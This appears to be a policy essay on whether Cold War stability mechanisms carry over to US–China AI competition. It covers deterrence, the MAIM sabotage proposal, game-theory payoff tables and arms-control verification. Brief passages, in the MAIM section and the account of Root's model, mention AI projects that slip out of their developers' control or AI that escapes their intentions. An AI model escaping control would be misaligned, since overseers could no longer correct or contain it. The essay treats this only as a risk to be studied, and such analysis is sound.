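# Whether Cold War stability mechanisms carry over to the US–China AI rivalry

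## The Cold War's stabilising mechanisms and the present AI rivalry

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began soon after the Second World War and ended in 1991. The two states built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and backed opposite sides in wars on several continents, but never went to war with each other. Scholars variously attribute the absence of direct war to the fear of nuclear retaliation, the simplicity of a contest with only two main players, the practices the two governments developed for handling crises, and luck.

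The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the thinking about how to keep that competition peaceful borrows from the Cold War. It is not obvious that these ideas carry over, because they were developed for missiles and bombs. Governments owned those weapons, satellites could often photograph them, and they had almost no civil use. AI models are software, and private firms build most of the leading ones. They are also dual use, meaning that they have both civil and military uses. The same model that drafts a contract can look for weaknesses in a power company's network.

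The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. By then their wartime alliance had collapsed. President Truman promised help to governments resisting communism in 1947, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949, and the United States, Canada and ten European states founded NATO in 1949. The Korean War lasted from 1950 to 1953, and the Soviet Union formed the Warsaw Pact with its own allies in 1955. Both sides tested long-range missiles in the late 1950s, which cut the warning time before an attack to about half an hour. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they set up a hotline in 1963 for urgent messages between the two governments, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them. Relations worsened again with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and stayed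 poor through the early 1980s. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The two countries signed a treaty cutting their long-range arsenals in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

### Two powers rather than many

Bipolarity is an international order in which two states are far stronger than all others, and the Cold War is the standard example. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued for decades that such an order is safer than one with several great powers, and he summarised the case in his 1988 article *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. He starts from anarchy, by which he means only that no authority above states keeps the peace among them. Each state therefore has to arm for its own safety. Its neighbours see the arms, cannot be sure of their purpose, and arm in turn. Political scientists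 call this the security dilemma, and because of it, states that want nothing but safety can still end up in an arms race. Waltz concludes that wars will keep happening, and he asks whether they happen less often with two great powers or with more.

When there are only two great powers, each knows which rival to watch. Truman could not dismiss North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as a quarrel among distant strangers, as the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had done with Czechoslovakia in 1938. A gain for the Soviet side looked like an American loss, and no third power was going to respond. With five great powers, each can hope that another will act, and an aggressor can hope that none will. Waltz gives two German examples, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg before the First World War and Hitler before the Second, both of whom gambled that their opponents would not unite.

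Waltz also argues that allies matter less to a superpower, which does not need them to survive and so cannot be dragged into a war by them. In 1914, Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse because it would then have stood alone in the middle of Europe, so the weaker and more reckless partner set the policy for both. France and Russia depended on each other in much the same way. In 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and hoped to present Washington with a fait accompli, the United States publicly opposed them and put Britain under financial pressure, at no risk to its own safety.

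The number of great powers also affects which mistakes governments tend to make. When there are several, the danger is miscalculation, in which a government misjudges who will fight and events escalate into a war between the great powers. When there are two, the danger is overreaction to minor events. Waltz thinks overreaction is much the lesser evil, since at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. His claim is about war between the great powers, not peace in general, as those limited wars include Korea and Vietnam, which killed millions. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he added that doubts about who is stronger multiply as the number of powers grows, and that the strength of a coalition is hard to estimate. Five powers have ten relationships to judge, not counting alliances, compared with one for two powers.

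Another of his reasons for the Cold War's stability applies poorly to the present. The American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other, so the two countries had less to quarrel about. The United States and China trade on an enormous scale, and the chips used to train AI models are among the things they quarrel about most.

Waltz attributed the peace between the superpowers to nuclear weapons as well as bipolarity. The two sides distrusted each other so deeply that, he thought, one of their crises might well have ended in war in an earlier age.

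### Deterrence and two kinds of stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the expected losses greater than the expected gains. Conventional forces deter unreliably, because an attacker may believe both that he will win and that he could live with losing. Nuclear weapons make the second belief very hard to hold. Waltz argues that a leader who has to wonder whether the country will lose two cities or ten stops thinking about which risks to run and starts thinking about how to avoid them. If an attacker could lose everything in retaliation, the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter him.

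Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Both superpowers spent heavily to get it, putting missiles on submarines, burying others in concrete silos and dispersing still more. In Waltz's view, a country needs only enough weapons to retaliate after such an attack, and any more would neither make it safer nor increase the threat to others.

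Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Equal numbers do not guarantee it, as a toy example makes clear. Suppose that two states have 100 missiles each, all in silos whose locations the other side knows, and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos, has nothing left, and faces 50 surviving missiles. Striking first would be mad. Now put ten warheads on each missile. Twenty missiles carry the 200 warheads that the job takes, all 100 enemy silos are gone, and the attacker still has 80 missiles in hand. Each side now does better by going first, and each knows this about the other. A government that would much rather not fight at all may fire anyway, because it expects to lose its whole force if it waits. (Real warheads miss, and submarines spoil the attack,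 which is a large part of why both navies wanted them.)

Arms-race stability is a condition, in the years between crises, in which neither side has a strong incentive to build up quickly to gain a decisive lead or prevent the other from gaining one. Secure second-strike forces should produce this stability, since no amount of building can then give either side such a lead. In practice, the superpowers kept building long after each could destroy the other. Waltz concedes that his theory does not explain this and says the explanation lies inside the two countries. This is a large gap in the theory, and a reason to doubt that AI rivals would stop racing merely because they had found some equivalent of the second strike.

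### Four mechanisms on top of deterrence

A government with every reason to avoid war can still misread a radar screen. Besides deterrence, four Cold War mechanisms made such errors less likely, or less likely to lead to war: a clear adversary, observable arsenals, direct communication, and learned crisis management.

In Waltz's argument, a clear adversary prevents war by removing doubt about who will resist, so nobody attacks in the hope that no one will respond. In the nuclear case, it also makes clear whom to retaliate against. For most of the Cold War, an American president who learned of a large missile attack would not have needed to ask who had launched it. Specialists call establishing who carried out an act or is responsible for it "attribution", and with ballistic missiles it was nearly trivial.

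During the Cold War, each side could observe the other's arsenal with its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. A government that can count its rival's silos, submarines and bombers can check for itself that its own second strike would survive, so it has less need to build for the worst case. Counting also made treaties with numerical limits possible, because each side could check many of the limits from a distance. But counting silos left out a crucial fact, the number of warheads on each missile. A photograph of 100 silo lids looks the same whether each missile underneath carries one warhead or ten.

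Direct communication helps when an event looks like an attack but isn't one, and when both leaders want a way out of a crisis but neither knows that the other does. John F. Kennedy saw the need for it early in his presidency. In February 1961 he wrote a letter to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which is quoted by Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history. Kennedy accepted that they would go on disagreeing about some problems. He proposed using diplomatic channels more for informal talk, to clear up misunderstandings rather than to negotiate. His reasoning concerns how two hostile governments handle their disagreements and has little to do with nuclear weapons, so it would read much the same if the quarrel were about something else.

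Agreed routines can do some of what an urgent message does, without anyone having to be on hand to receive one. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as giving notice of military exercises or reporting accidents, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting weapons. In 1971, for example, without giving up any warheads, Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of nuclear war.

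Learned crisis management is the hardest of the four mechanisms to define. On this account, officials on both sides learned from experience which moves frightened the other, how to leave an opponent room to retreat, and how to keep their own forces from acting faster than diplomacy could. Scholars use the term nuclear learning for the process by which leaders and institutions changed their beliefs and policies through experience with nuclear weapons. Waltz observed that two states with isolationist traditions and a reputation for impulsiveness had turned out to be cautious and forbearing whenever it mattered. But he attributed this more to the two-power structure, in which recklessness brings swift punishment, than to any particular experience they had shared.

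Any two leading powers should become cautious if the structure of their rivalry produces caution, but China may lack that caution if it came from particular crises and negotiations in which China took no part. Daly and Litwak (2024), in *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China*, lean towards the second explanation. They write that the American–Soviet negotiations of the early 1970s made parity and mutual vulnerability the accepted basis of strategic stability, and that China has studied this shared learning but did not take part in it. They expect this gap to hamper efforts to reduce risk from the outset. By their account, Beijing's position is that the United States and China lack the strategic parity that would justify such a dialogue.

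### The AI rivalry in late 2026

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Most people use these models as chatbots, but developers increasingly offer them as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools with limited human supervision. An agent might spend several hours writing and testing a program. Security officials worry that one might also infiltrate a company's network. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run AI models, and it comes from data centres full of specialised chips.

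An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Users can host such a model privately, adapt it and save money. They can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute regards the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible but wants the benefits weighed against it.

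In the United States the leading developers are private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China's best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the e-commerce group Alibaba, but the field there is wide and its leaders change often. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counts 50 major American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, and contrasts a few big private laboratories in the United States with a mixture of companies, universities and state-backed programmes in China. American firms mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while Chinese firms, which are short of high-end chips,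 have released dozens of open models that DW (2026) describes as based on "good enough" technology.

China is weakest in compute. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, examines the advantages that Americans often credit to China and finds that none makes up for its shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of the electricity China consumes, and that cheap power helps firms run inefficient chips without supplying the advanced chips and memory they lack. American export controls aim to maintain this shortage. Chinese firms reduced the controls' effect by renting capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Commerce Department tightened its rules, according to the November 2026 Tom's Hardware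 article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers on 8 September of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that they owe their progress to it. Whoever is right, the American and Chinese economies are much less separate than the economies Waltz had in mind. Soviet engineers stole American designs, but Chinese developers also rent American-designed equipment, which Soviet engineers did not do.

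The best Chinese AI models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The gap may have grown since. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. These figures call for some caution, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that put Chinese models slightly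 further behind, and the nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware reports is a projection.

Other figures make the race look almost level. Stanford's index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. These results conflict less than they appear to with a lag of seven or eight months, because when the leading models score close together on a test, a couple of points can be all that separates a new release from one half a year older. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial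 Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because American firms had released newer models, The Korea Times notes.

Hacking skill matters more to the question of war and peace than an average over many tests, and the gap there is of similar size. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested open-weight models and estimated that the two leaders, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

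A lead of this size is hard to reconcile with arms-race stability, because it is large enough to be worth having, if AI comes to decide military contests, and small enough to lose. The AI rivalry also appears to lack a point at which a state has enough, which nuclear weapons provided, at least in theory, and which Waltz could identify for a nuclear power. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and US policy suggested that a larger lead is always better.

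Only some of the mechanisms that stabilised the Cold War depended on nuclear weapons in this way. Deterrence required retaliatory forces that could survive an attack, and satellite monitoring required objects that could be photographed from above, but Kennedy's case for talking informally to Khrushchev depended on neither. For the United States and China, the unresolved question is which mechanisms require a feature of nuclear weapons and which require only that both governments fear the same outcome.

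## The case that deterrence between two powers carries over

Henry Kissinger, who negotiated with Moscow for President Nixon, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis, thought leaders facing AI should start from what the nuclear powers had learned. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they write that only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. For a short time, the two governments could therefore agree between themselves on limits to the most dangerous uses.

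Kissinger and Allison's lesson from the Cold War is partly about fear. By 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike, and both governments came to see that neither could escape this kind of vulnerability. But the rivals also shared some interests. Neither wanted other states to get the bomb, so they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Each would have been in danger if terrorists had stolen the other's weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their own. Kissinger and Allison stress that some of this cooperation came while each side was still doing all it could to gain superiority. This matters for the present rivalry because Beijing's position is that it lacks parity with Washington.

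In 1946 the United States proposed handing all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, and the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. Kissinger and Allison regard calls for a six-month pause in AI development, or for a global body to control it, as repeats of such proposals. They say no great power has ever given up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

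They add that policymakers can't simply copy Cold War methods, because private firms lead AI development, nobody can count AI models the way they counted missiles, and the technology moves too fast for decades of negotiation. They still think that nuclear lessons, if adapted, are the best guidance available. They recommend a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, a joint advisory group of scientists and, in the longer run, an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

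The shared interest in stopping the spread of the technology looks weaker today than it did in 1968, since Chinese firms publish strong open-weight models. Kissinger and Allison's argument also leaves out what would deter an AI superpower the way the threat of retaliation deterred the nuclear ones.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and reply to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

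The case begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI models do AI research fully autonomously and each generation builds the next. Their reply to critics who point out that the United States and China are only months apart is that even a tiny lead could become impossible to close once research runs at machine speed.

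A state has reason to fear its rival's AI project whether the project succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival can dictate terms, and no earlier promise would bind it. If the developers lose control of what they have built, the danger extends beyond their own country.

So the other state would try to disable the project first. Its options range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects vulnerable because their hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather put into the race.

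If both governments can foresee all this, the leader has little reason to pay for a project that its rival will wreck before it pays off, and the follower has less need for an emergency programme of its own. The MAIM proposal holds that the great powers are already approaching this condition, but that it needs upkeep:

- Each side must know that the other is ready to act, and know that the other knows the same about it.
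- Both must understand the steps of escalation, so that a minor act of interference is a warning and not the opening of a war.
- Data centres should stand far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill large numbers of people.
- Inspection should let each side tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also ask governments not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. The superpowers set a Cold War precedent for this in 1972 when they limited their own missile defences, odd as it seems to ask a state to leave its most valuable research open to attack.

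The comparison with MAD breaks down over what each side threatens to do. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it has happened, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop the rival's project from working, which they call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare this to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. The superpowers' history is not encouraging about denial. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and strong reasons to keep it, yet it did not attack the Soviet project.

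### Restraint as a two-player game

A small game with invented numbers makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Two states each choose between restraint and a bid for dominance. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one bid succeeds, the winner gains 10 and the other state loses 20, whether or not it also made a bid. If neither state wins, a state whose bid was sabotaged loses 5, for the wasted money and the crisis that follows. If both bids succeed, neither state dominates and both score 0. For now, the game assumes that carrying out sabotage does not lower a state's score.

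Suppose that each side always notices a rival's bid and succeeds in sabotaging it four times in five. A state that bids against a restrained rival has a one-in-five chance of gaining 10 and a four-in-five chance of losing 5, for an average of −2. It would do better to hold back, which scores 0. Restraint is also better if the rival bids, because it averages −4 while bidding averages −4.8. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, which means that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

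Now suppose that sabotage works only 40 per cent of the time. A state that bids alone gains 4 on average, and one that holds back while its rival bids loses 12. Both states therefore bid and average −3.2, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Poor intelligence has the same effect. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time but half of all bids go unnoticed, the chance of stopping a bid is again 40 per cent.

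| Choices | Average score if sabotage stops 80% of bids | Average score if sabotage stops 40% of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This state bids, the rival holds back | −2 | 4 |
| This state holds back, the rival bids | −4 | −12 |
| Both states bid | −4.8 | −3.2 |

With these payoffs, a lone bid is worth making whenever the chance of stopping it is below two thirds. If the chance is between two thirds and about 76 per cent, the game has two equilibria, because each government does best by matching what its rival does. The outcome then depends on what each expects the other to do.

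In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) derive much the same structure by modifying the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They count the harm from possible catastrophes against racing, and they lower the value of winning because the winner might not achieve dominance. With these changes, racing is no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. They add that a government that starts racing may convince its rival to race too.

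The table assumes that a state which notices a bid will act, but that depends on how much the state would lose by sabotaging it. Doing nothing about a bid that would otherwise succeed loses the state 20 points. Sabotage that works four times in five saves 16 of those points on average, so it is worth doing only if the sabotage itself loses the state fewer than 16. Covert interference might well meet that condition. But a missile strike with a one-in-five risk of a war that scores −100 would lose 20 points on average. A rational government would not order it, and a rival that understood this would not be deterred by the threat. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND makes a similar objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says the threat behind MAIM "just isn't credible", because neither country has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons.

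In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives rough probabilities for a case in which the United States pursues superintelligence and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent, which is fairly high given that Delaney helped write one of the main critiques of MAIM. But this is largely the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, whereas MAIM's advocates hope that the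 threat alone will keep the peace.

Delaney doubts the first step mainly because even a superintelligence might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Dozens of warheads could survive, and a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. If he is right, nuclear deterrence itself carries over, because the existing missiles would still protect both countries and neither would need to resort to sabotage.

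Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result with a more formal model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, mutual cooperation between the United States and China would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, so both countries carry out sabotage instead of only threatening it. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. However, Root also finds that cumulative dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes its developers' intentions, could create conditions for cooperation.

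An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that shared danger is unlikely to restrain anyone. Everyone bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the benefits, so on this reasoning rational states accept the risk and race. MAIM has an advantage here because a state that races bears the loss itself if its project is wrecked.

### Red lines and retaliation

Wildeford raises several objections to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney. One is that an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Delaney adds that the leading state could expand its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, so that its rival never has an obvious moment to intervene.

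Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival appears eager to test the threshold. The example offers some support for the argument, although a state might have many other reasons not to attack the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early, limited acts of sabotage to show a rival where the line is.

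Recursion may be hard to recognise. Their definition requires AI research to be fully autonomous, not just assisted by AI. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, because coding agents do so much engineering. A government would have to decide how much human involvement must disappear before it attacks.

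David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspection would let states set earlier red lines with more margin. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a 2023 proposal with the same weak point. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Like MAIM, his plan depends on there being a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

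Wildeford and Delaney also argue that MAIM has no equivalent of assured retaliation, and that the victim of sabotage may never learn who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this applies the wrong standard, because under MAIM a state acts before it is attacked, and the risk of losing a project deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This answers the objection well for the state whose project is at risk, but less well for the potential saboteur, which in a crisis might be blamed for a failure it did not cause.

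Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a more damaging point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it almost no extra reason not to try. In the game, this changes the penalty for a failed bid from −5 to 0, which makes a bid worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a determined racer, which would have to spend heavily on protection, might switch to less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This could slow a race, but a state that keeps racing has not been deterred. Their better reply is that they do not believe a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. That restores the penalty, because the state would lose more than its project if the conflict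 escalated.

### Pressure to strike early

Sabotage works better before a project is well defended. Suppose it works four times in five now but only two times in five once the rival has fortified its data centres, and a government thinks there is an even chance that the rival will make a bid. If the government strikes now, it takes the full loss that comes with carrying out sabotage, plus an average of 2 points from the chance that the bid goes ahead and succeeds anyway. If it waits, it takes half the loss from carrying out sabotage on average, since there may be no bid to stop, plus an average of 6 points because sabotage is more likely to fail. It therefore does better to strike on suspicion whenever the loss from carrying out sabotage is below 8 points. This is a failure of crisis stability, as when a government expects to lose its missiles if it waits to launch them.

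Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear the later stages most. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model in a hidden data centre might then fire missiles at the site and start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues add that fear alone can make states quick to attack. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to defeat such efforts, but a government in a crisis may act before it knows who is right.

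Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but attribute the problem to the race to superintelligence, which they argue would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think agreed steps and inspection would give states a safer way to act on their fears. They are right that these fears do not originate with MAIM. But MAIM also requires states to keep their AI projects vulnerable, which tempts rivals to attack early. Cold War strategists generally wanted each side's weapons to be protected and its cities exposed. MAIM cannot easily follow that approach, because protecting an AI project does not make peace more secure if it leaves missiles as the only way to stop the project.

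Another danger is that someone important does not understand how deterrence is meant to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM restrains only governments that already believe in it, and they borrow a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might not see an American project as a threat until very late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones, and note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it. That makes it likely that the agencies will be ready, but it is weaker evidence that a president will understand a warning.

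Both sides of the debate agree that MAIM could only be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, until dangerous projects no longer depend on large data centres. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a pause of even a few years would allow time for safety research, and because a race carries its own risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja now present MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years while states develop a system they can verify, which is a more modest claim than the comparison with MAD suggests.

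Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose reducing what a state gains from AI dominance. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. If these preparations halved the value of dominance in the game, from 10 to 5, sabotage would have to stop only half of all bids for dominance, instead of two thirds, to make restraint worthwhile. If they also halved the loss to the other state, that state would have less reason to strike early. But Washington might struggle to pursue this strategy and MAIM together, because Beijing could see a more resilient American AI industry as preparation for a bid.

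## The case that AI lacks the conditions Cold War stability needed

The debate over MAIM starts from the fact that two powers lead in AI. Many sceptics start from the technology instead. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned, disagree about what makes a race to AGI dangerous, but they broadly agree that traditional arms control suits it badly. Their scepticism belongs to a more general argument:

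1. Each of the Cold War's stabilising mechanisms depended on some fact about nuclear weapons or their owners.
2. The facts that mattered were that the weapons were distinct from the civil economy, that each side could count the other's, that governments owned them, and that the balance changed slowly.
3. AI meets none of these conditions.
4. Two AI powers therefore can't expect to have the mechanisms merely because there are two of them.

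The conclusion does not rule out governments building the mechanisms in some other way. It also depends on the claim that each mechanism needed its condition, and one way to assess that claim is to consider what would fail without each condition.

Unlike a missile base, which had only a military purpose, a data centre can train a model that designs weapons and run a shopping site in the same week. A government therefore can't easily tell from outside when its rival is arming, and neither government can offer to give up the military use without giving up part of its economy. This would weaken treaties and any form of deterrence that depends on noticing a rival's bid for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

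If governments cannot count weapons, they lose the reassurance and the numerical limits that counting allowed. Rendall and colleagues point out that estimates of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Waltz saw an advantage in a two-power rivalry because each side has only one relationship to judge, but this helps little if neither can judge it.

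Government ownership mattered most during a crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each promise to hold back forces under their own command. A president who promises to stop an AI agent run by a private company may need the company's help to keep the promise, or even to find out what the agent is doing, so promises made over a hotline would be less reliable.

Slow change during the Cold War gave officials time to learn. Twenty-three years passed between the first Soviet bomb and the first limits on long-range missiles, and lessons from one crisis were still useful in the next. AI developers might release several new generations of models before officials learn to handle one.

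The claims that slow change is always safer and that AI has ended it are less certain. Kreps and her colleagues disagree about them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which governments guess at each other's progress, so faster and more open development might be more stable. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. James Fearon argues that a disarming strike would not be reliable, because nobody could test one realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its forces at random. If he is right, each country will still be able to destroy the other however quickly its rival's models improve, and the third step of the argument is overstated.

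### The same two powers, with different technologies

The best evidence for the argument comes from the Cold War. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines how the civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves affected attempts to limit them. It separates two properties that the term "dual use" combines. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating when distinguishability is low, and inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

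| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civil versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: states could check limits in several ways | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits with restricted inspections or none |
| Military and civil versions are hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

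Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control falls into a "dead zone" when a technology has many uses that are hard to tell apart. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have solved this problem, but the administration feared they would reveal too much about American space systems. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed missile treaties with elaborate inspections in 1987 and 1991. There were two superpowers throughout, so their number can't explain why one negotiation failed and the others succeeded. The two sides may have wanted the missile treaties more, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology is only one influence on arms control.

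They place AI in the dead zone. Any sign that a system had a military purpose would probably lie deep in its code, and an inspector who could examine that code might also learn about other military forces and commercial products. In 2023, they considered the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable.

Their findings also correct the argument's account of nuclear technology. Plants that enriched uranium for power stations could enrich it for bombs, as an American official complained in 1955. It helped that the nuclear industry was separate from most other activity, because an inspector who saw everything in a fuel plant learned little about the rest of a country's forces. The difficulty of telling military from civilian technology can also change. Until about 1970 it was hard to tell long-range missiles from rockets for space launches, but by then the superpowers were putting missiles in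 underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites.

In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, the same two scholars propose making such a change on purpose, through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have a reason to join, because those that stayed out could lose access to lucrative markets. However, it is unclear how a watermark would expose a government that left it off.

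### What scholars take from nuclear history

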